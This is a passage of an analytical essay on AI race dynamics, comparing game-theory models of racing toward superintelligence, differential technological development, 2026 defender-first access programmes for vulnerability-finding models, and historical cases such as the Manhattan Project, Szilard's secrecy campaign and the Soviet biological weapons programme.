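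Other work points to the same temptation, with some limits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate model of risky technology races, implies that a laggard gambles on a risky technology only if the laggard is fairly capable and the rivalry is bitter, and otherwise waits until it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports its main finding in its title. In the game behind that experiment, unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does, so a player who considers only the current round will never choose safety. Two players who always choose safety earn 59 points each on average, while two who never choose it earn 68 if they escape disaster. Safety is therefore better for the pair only when the total risk of disaster is above 13 per cent.

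#### What the model takes for granted

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still goes on to build ASI, with no risk of losing control, and at W = 1 the other gets nothing. The model therefore describes an agreement to develop ASI carefully, which is less than a moratorium. Under a moratorium, neither state would build ASI, so one that broke the agreement would have no competitor and would be certain to win unless it lost control. The first threshold would then rise from 1.6 to 2.3 for a state that values a world without ASI at 0.5, and to 3.7 for a state that values such a world at only 0.3, perhaps because it is unhappy with its present place in the world.

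The thresholds also depend on whether leaders believe the chance of losing control is 15 per cent. The formula for B ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken, so a state that sees little danger in racing also gains little by it. But leaders may well believe that racing is both fast and fairly safe. If B stays at 1.5 but they put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent, the two thresholds rise to about 38 and 171. A leader who thinks this way is in a prisoner's dilemma even if he considers a catastrophe thirty times as bad as winning is good.

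Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI summit that November. But most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. One of their examples is President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Much of the evidence also concerns researchers and the public, while the outcome in the model depends on the opinion of the people who decide.

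### Which game the racers are playing

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the race to AGI can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game much like the trust dilemma, though the report's title mentions only the first. A country gets a payoff of A for developing AGI first and B for coming second. If it develops AGI carefully while its rival accelerates, its chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country that accelerates alone gains 16 before subtracting c, so restraint is stable only if c is above 16.

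This is the same comparison as the first threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a state weighs its extra chance of winning against the expected harm from catastrophe. The two models differ when the rival is already racing. In the RAND model, one accelerating country exposes everyone to the full harm, so the other might as well accelerate too, however great the harm is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses may still win and thereby prevent the catastrophe.

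The way the two sides' risks combine therefore matters, as well as their size. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) makes this point with two examples about AI that designs better AI. In one, the two sides' risks add up, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Starting adds the same danger whatever the other side does, so a side willing to follow is also willing to go first. In the other, whoever starts first creates all the danger, and joining in afterwards adds none. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side has good reason not to start but no reason to stay out once the other has started. Conitzer took up the question after some participants at an October 2026 AI safety event objected to calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

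Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma because they think the prize and the danger necessarily rise together. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which is when ASI's makers would be most likely to lose control of it. The prospect of that advantage would also give a nuclear-armed rival the most reason to attack the project before it was finished. In the terms used above, whatever pushes W towards 1 also raises C or the chance of incurring it.

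This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because the winner will dominate everyone. It is weaker against someone who expects a large advantage from years of steady progress, where W might be 0.7 and the danger modest. The predicted harm to democracy also depends on whose payoffs we count, because a leader who controlled the ASI might see the extra power as a gain.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues for racing without assuming that superintelligence is safe. He thinks a neck-and-neck race would be the most dangerous situation, and that a lead of two years instead of two months could give the United States the time it needs to make the technology safe. He also thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be unstable, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

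*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to the first half of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a leader in its model takes more precautions when its lead is longer. But the teams in that model can't change their capabilities, so racing can't lengthen a lead. If both countries speed up, the gap between them may stay the same while both take more risks. And if the United States did pull further ahead, the Subversion case suggests that it would have less reason to cut corners and China would have more. His plan therefore works only if the leader uses its extra time for safety and the laggard can't take advantage of the leader's caution.

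#### Playing more than once

States choose repeatedly, and whether this helps them cooperate is also in dispute. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any year, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. Suppose the prize for accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 10, but careful development earns a country 1 more each year in the meantime. Careful development by both countries is then stable as long as AGI has less than about a 9 per cent chance of arriving in a given year. Cooperation that works while AGI is far off could therefore break down as AGI gets close.

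Even this holds only if careful development is more profitable in the meantime, which is doubtful for companies that compete for customers by releasing better models. If accelerating earns more each year, that profit is another reason to race.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, is more pessimistic. In his basic game, the United States and China would get the most growth from cooperation but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, the chance of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

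### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of these ideas, because the Americans raced against a rival who had almost stopped running.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Many scientists who later joined the American project were refugees from Hitler and feared that Germany was ahead.

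In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The physicists carried on with a small reactor programme that never achieved a chain reaction. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that year, and by 1944 it was spending 0.4 per cent of its national income on it, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

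American officials learned how far Germany had got towards a bomb only when Allied troops reached the German laboratories. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the armies across Europe to investigate. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not need to use its own, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

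Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project that December. He had joined only because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who resigned for reasons of conscience. By his account, some of his colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, and others wanted to put off the question until the war with Japan was over. The project continued to the Trinity test seven months later, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

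The United States kept racing after the news from Strasbourg, which it should not have done in a pure trust dilemma, where a country races only for fear that its rival will. By then the government had other reasons to want the bomb. A committee overseeing the project had discussed using it against the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The builders also saw little danger to themselves. Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed this was very unlikely. In terms of the RAND model, the prize was still large and the shared danger seemed close to zero, so racing was the better choice with or without a German rival.

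Rotblat's own preferences did fit a trust dilemma. But people in the same project can have different preferences, and a government that wants to stop has to overrule everyone who has another reason to continue. An AI company that races for fear of China also earns revenue and prestige from its models, so it might continue even if China stopped.

The case is a limited test because the news came late, in the middle of a war, after the government had spent most of the money. The same discovery in 1942 might have changed much more. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

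### How misjudging a rival keeps a race going

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own instead of giving up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 American ones.

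Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by honestly disclosing what it had. But most of the American build-up came after the truth was known, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles. As with the fear of a German bomb, a mistaken fear started a programme that continued after the mistake was corrected.

Such mistakes are hard to correct in time because finding no sign of a secret programme is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is racing. Its spies, who would detect a secret programme only one time in five, find nothing. The chance that the rival is holding back rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. In the worked example above, a state that puts C at 2 needs to be 79 per cent sure that its rival is holding back before it pauses, so it keeps racing. Finding nothing could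 persuade it to pause only if its spies would detect a secret programme at least about 73 per cent of the time.

If both sides race as a precaution, each will take the other's racing as evidence that the precaution was needed. A government that sees its rival racing usually cannot tell whether the rival wants to win or is afraid of losing, and in a trust dilemma the government will race in either case. A laboratory's public pledge to slow down does little to change this unless outsiders can check it.

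## Developing protection before the danger, and what one defector changes

Differential technological development calls for both delaying dangerous technology and developing protection faster. Delay needs much more cooperation, because one defector can undo it even if everyone else complies. Rivals who can't trust each other to slow down can still work faster on protection, such as a vaccine, because a defector can't stop them.

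### What to delay and what to hasten

When Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, biology was one of his examples. He wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as the code locks on American nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

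Even if every technology eventually arrives, the order matters, because the harm depends partly on how long people live with a danger before they have protection against it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes seriously the conjecture that every important capability will eventually exist unless scientific progress stops altogether. He sees no strong reason, though, why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. Cryptographers are now trying to have protection ready first by developing codes meant to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break nearly all current encryption.

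Sandberg also looked at past attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans tended to hold when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight, when they had strong reasons to want it, or when many parties had a say. None of the bans worked completely. Advanced AI has features of both groups, because training a leading model takes huge data centres but many developers badly want one.

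Deliberately speeding up a technology's development can work well. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete, but people kept improving it, and the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90 per cent.

### Five developers and one protection

Suppose protection against a dangerous technology will be ready in year 8, and five developers could have the technology in years 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12. *Exposure* is the time during which the technology exists but the protection does not. The table shows how exposure depends on who holds back until year 8.

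| Who holds back | Technology arrives | Exposure | Lead of the first to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Year 4 | 4 years | 1 year |
| The year-4 developer | Year 5 | 3 years | 2 years |
| The year-4 and year-5 developers | Year 7 | 1 year | 1 year |
| The year-4, year-5 and year-7 developers | Year 8 | None | None |
| The year-4 and year-7 developers, while the year-5 developer defects | Year 5 | 3 years | 3 years |

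If each year of exposure carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would be 34 per cent with no restraint, 27 per cent with the defector and zero if all three early developers waited.

A delay lasts only until the first developer that isn't holding back builds the technology. Once the year-5 developer has defected, the year-7 developer's restraint does not improve safety, because exposure lasts three years either way. The restraint only lengthens the defector's lead from two years to three.

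The defector therefore gets its lead because the others hold back. In an open race, the year-5 developer would have come second, a year behind. If it defects after the other two agree to wait, it can have a three-year monopoly. Adding members to an agreement means more developers hold back, which can make the agreement safer if everyone keeps it but also more tempting to break.

If researchers finish the protection a year early, in year 7, exposure falls from four years to three with no restraint, and from three years to two with the defector. The defector's monopoly also shrinks to two years if the others go ahead once they are protected. The year-7 developer no longer has to wait, so an agreement needs two members instead of three. Persuading only the year-4 developer to hold back would also have cut exposure by a year, but that developer would have had to agree to give up first place,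 whereas nobody has to consent to speeding up the protection.

### The deliberate defector and the mistaken one

A deliberate defector knows the technology is dangerous and goes ahead because it wants the lead. The Soviet Union did this when it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. A mistaken defector goes ahead because it wrongly believes the technology is safe or the protection is good enough, not because it wants an advantage.

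The difference matters most in a trust dilemma, where an actor who trusts the others has no reason to defect deliberately, but a mistake can still end the arrangement.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such mistakes in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everybody, such as releasing a new organism into the environment. Suppose the act would in fact be harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, all n of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

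1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.05, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 14 per cent for the three developers that have to wait in the example, 40 per cent for 10 actors and 64 per cent for 20. A group of careful actors can therefore be quite likely to do something that almost all of them consider a mistake.

Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that at least one goes ahead is lower than the formula gives. But they also have to decide more than once. If ten actors each make a fresh judgement in three successive years, there are thirty chances of an error, and that chance rises from 40 to 79 per cent.

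Sandberg recommends better coordination, or at least pooling what the actors know. If the ten actors agreed to go ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 40 per cent to about three in a million, again assuming independent errors. But a deliberate defector would ignore the vote. Better evidence might encourage the defector, since proof that a technology is dangerous is often also proof that it is powerful.

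The curse becomes an advantage for protective technology. If each of ten funders has only a 20 per cent chance of seeing the value of a good project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is still 89 per cent.

### What one actor can supply for everyone

The economist Scott Barrett drew a related distinction in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about benefits that no country can keep to itself. One country with good enough rockets could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, so Barrett calls asteroid defence a *single best effort*. Eradicating smallpox was a *weakest link* problem, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived.

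Delaying a dangerous technology is like eradicating smallpox, because success depends on whoever does least. Inventing a protection is more like deflecting an asteroid, because one successful effort can be enough. This is a good reason to work on protection when trust is scarce, since a government can fund a vaccine without its rivals' agreement.

But people also have to use the invention. A vaccine protects mainly the people who take it, and a software patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Barrett calls a benefit that depends on everyone's combined contribution an *aggregate effort*. A few people who refuse don't ruin it, as they could ruin eradication, but one brilliant laboratory can't supply it alone. According to Sandberg, American officers resented even the code locks on nuclear weapons, and the armed forces took many years to put them properly into use.

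### Letting defenders go first

In the five-developer example, the protection arrives in year 8 whatever the developers do. But sometimes nobody can develop the protection without having the dangerous technology. Suppose it takes four years of work with the technology. If the first three developers wait for protection, that work can't begin until the year-9 developer arrives. Exposure then runs from year 9 to year 13, so waiting has postponed the four years of exposure without shortening them.

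One way around this is to build the technology and give defenders access to it before anyone else. Two AI companies tried this in 2026 with models that are good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. That skill is useful both for breaking into software and for repairing it.

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company believed such models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that others would soon have similar ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

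#### Many flaws, few repairs

Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the defenders, the company and about 50 partners, had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 possible flaws that the model rated as serious in open-source software. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were confirmed as serious.

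Repairing them took much longer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Organisations that repair their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser.

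By October the reported numbers were far larger. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from just 33 organisations. It counts over 135,000 vulnerabilities in total, including Anthropic's own finds, and over 9,300 released patches. Unless each patch fixed more than seven vulnerabilities on average, most were still open.

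An outside count is less favorable, though it covers only the open-source findings in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in September. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and the ledger probably misses some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September when its ledger showed 202, though both totals are tiny compared with the number of findings.

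VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. This may mean that the company exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck argues, but it could also mean that the vulnerabilities were fixed in time.

#### A head start of three weeks

On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, Willison (2026) pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Both models had completed a simulated attack on a company network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

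OpenAI had never agreed to wait, so it was a non-participant and broke no promise. Anthropic was in much the same position as the year-4 developer that holds back alone, and the delay ended when the next developer arrived. The delay lasted three weeks, not much longer than it took to patch a single serious flaw.

The comparison slightly understates the head start, because a public model can refuse dangerous requests and GPT-5.5 was available to defenders as well. The bigger concern is open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. If the four-to-seven-month lag the Institute measured for such models applied here too, open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026.

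#### OpenAI's programme and the problem of whom to admit

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for approved customers who test systems by attacking them, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described in August. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of Red customers a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it used the model to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. It sent software maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Independent evidence for these results is limited so far. Sending a patch with each report is a sensible response to what happened with Glasswing, though maintainers still have to check it.

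OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a smaller but more persuasive case. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already observed, so the defenders caught up with attackers who had been ahead of them.

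Both companies have to decide who counts as a defender. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, the engineer Max Justicz told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours, the model had found a flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running the Ubuntu operating system. Such a light check may not keep attackers out. But if the companies restrict defenders too tightly, attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards while defenders have to use something weaker.

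Small organisations may also fall behind those with privileged access. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic arguing that no contract should stop Glasswing's members from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened its rules so that members could share key findings outside the programme.

### Doubts about choosing the order

Protection can also double as a weapon outside cybersecurity. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a country could develop a vaccine as part of a plan for biological warfare and deny it to everyone else. He still thinks vaccines are protective on balance. Sharing them widely removes much of the problem, because a disease does little harm to people who are immune to it.

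It can also be hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people today would call work on superintelligence protective.

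These examples show that people often judge badly, but Sandberg thinks foresight works better when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one long before anybody built it, by comparing the energies involved. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about a technology's consequences often agree about what would make it safer.

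Some protection also works without anyone knowing what the threat will be. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a change to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. After Anthropic used Claude to look for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily, OpenSSH's developers put about a fifth of the program's code beyond the reach of users who haven't logged in. Every unknown flaw in that code is now harder to exploit, even if the developers never find it.

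A defence can also be dangerous by weakening deterrence. President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield was meant only to stop incoming missiles, but as Nielsen notes, many analysts feared that it would make an American first strike more likely. By Fearon's reasoning, an adversary that expects to lose its deterrent may attack before the shield is finished.

This is a strong objection to defences that shelter one country from retaliation. It is much weaker against vaccines and software repairs, which don't affect nuclear deterrence and can protect both sides, as when Chinese and American users install the same browser patch.

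### When one defector does little harm

How much damage a defector does depends partly on the kind of danger. Bostrom thought imperfect enforcement might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because one cheating factory adds only a little to the harm. But he thought a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. Most of the following reasons for comfort don't help once a danger of that kind has escaped.

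The defector may be too slow to matter. In the example, the year-9 and year-12 developers could ignore the agreement without adding any exposure. A defector that finishes early may also be too weak to exploit its success, as the United States was in 1946, when it had only nine bombs.

When a technology takes many difficult steps to develop, others have more ways to hold a defector back. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print computer chips, and the United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up, having heard from several people in the industry that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy. If a supplier like this cuts off the developer due to finish in year 5, and finding a replacement takes three years, the developer will finish in year 8, when the protection is ready.

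Rivals may also be able to restart quickly if they notice the breach. If the year-4 developer resumes as soon as the year-5 developer has the technology, and needs six months to finish, the defector's monopoly lasts six months instead of three years. This removes most of the reward for a deliberate defector, but it doesn't discourage a mistaken one, which wasn't seeking the lead. Exposure still lasts three years, and for most of that time two developers could cause a disaster instead of one.

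Staying ready to restart also creates a problem before anyone defects. A developer that keeps its team and equipment within six months of success has a six-month breakout time, and its rivals can't easily tell whether it is guarding against a breach or preparing one.

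## What happened when one party broke restraint: four cases

In 1939 an attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret ended when a French laboratory refused to go along, and in 1961 the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. But the ban on biological weapons survived an enormous Soviet violation, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test. In each case one party went ahead while others held back, so comparing them should show when a single defector does lasting damage.

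### Szilard's appeal for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. In a *chain reaction*, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries (Spencer Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

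Szilard learned in New York in January 1939 that German chemists had discovered fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group working on fission in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that British, French and American physicists discuss fission privately and publish nothing if it turned out to release neutrons. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Weeks went by without a cable, and a letter from Fermi mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported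 in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

By then Fermi's group had found the same thing. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to do the same, so only the French still had to agree.

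Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and a day or so later he told the Americans that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. The French thought a bomb was many years away, because they imagined one made of tons of natural uranium. They wanted to develop nuclear power and might have trouble getting money for it if someone else published first. The appeal had come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr, and the French doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual promise. They had also read that the Washington group had already announced the discovery, but that group had seen only the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

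Joliot had promised nothing, so he was a non-participant rather than a defector. His reasons for publishing fit both games described earlier. The prospect of funding would have tempted him even if he had trusted everyone else, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But he also expected others to publish if he didn't, as in a trust dilemma, and a letter from Fermi might have removed that fear.

#### What the April paper changed

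Columbia soon gave up and released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the overestimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. To sustain a chain reaction, at least one neutron from each fission has to split another nucleus. With Columbia's estimate of two neutrons, half would have to succeed, while with 3.5, fewer than a third would be enough.

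In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about the discovery, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. George Thomson warned the British government. Weart thinks the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He judges that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously".

That may be too harsh, because the paper alerted Hitler's enemies as well as his officials. British research later helped convince the American government that a bomb was feasible, while the German programme never came close to one. German physicists also knew about fission already and might soon have measured the neutrons themselves. Joliot's group gained scientific priority and a leading position in reactor research, but had little time to use either because Germany conquered France in June 1940. Two of his colleagues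 took their work to Britain.

### The secret that held, and what the silence revealed

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who refrained from publishing, since they had not yet made their names and would be giving up more than he was.

That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate. They found that it absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

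German scientists measured carbon themselves later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the graphite, and army officials apparently thought purer graphite would cost too much. Secrecy may therefore have mattered less than it seems. Secrecy also misled the British, who were allies and also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

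In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, that described the first step towards making plutonium. They hadn't realised it had anything to do with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a system of voluntary censorship. Journals sent papers on fission to his committee, which circulated the sensitive ones privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

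Breit's plan resembled the one Joliot had rejected, but the circumstances were more favorable. Breit wrote on behalf of the National Research Council, he needed only American journals to agree, and France was falling. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The secrecy that hid the graphite figure also revealed that there was something to hide. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on fission. He found that they had stopped publishing on the subject and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

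### A violation hidden for seventeen years

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned its members from developing, making or keeping such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, yet it was beginning a "massive expansion" of its weapons programme when it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

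The Soviet Union could run a new weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention because the convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The work was also easy to disguise, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines and did make some.

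#### How large it was

The most detailed figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, who moved to the United States in 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his estimate of about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Biopreparat had some 40,000 employees, the Ministry of Defence about 15,000 at five institutes, and the Ministry of Agriculture about 10,000 who worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The rest worked at other institutes. Some accounts give Biopreparat closer to 30,000, and Alibek himself counted only about 9,000 of its employees as scientists and engineers. The American programme employed about 4,000 people at its wartime peak, so the Soviet programme was far larger even by the low estimates.

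The military share of the staff is the most doubtful figure. Alibek gives the Ministry of Defence less than half as many people as Biopreparat. But Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme with Milton Leitenberg, describes the military part as larger and more important, and says that defectors and other insiders had revealed only the supposedly civilian side. Alibek's senior post was in Biopreparat, on that civilian side, so his figure for the military institutes is an outsider's estimate.

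#### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders apparently believed that the United States was cheating as well. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by spreading false stories that American biological weapons work had continued in secret after 1969, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), which reports the findings of Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They think the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, which violated the treaty.

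A false belief can be only part of the explanation. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Stalin, and leading scientists used the promise of new weapons to win money for genetic research. Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) explains that before 1972 both countries had used traditional selection to improve their germs, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics. Genetic engineering offered a more direct way to do this. The Soviet Union may therefore have wanted the programme whatever the Americans were doing, and may have found it convenient to believe the worst of them.

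#### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. The Soviet government denied any such accident, and several Western experts found its explanation plausible.

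Outsiders had no way to check the Soviet claim that bad meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on a single day, a pattern that bad meat could hardly have produced.

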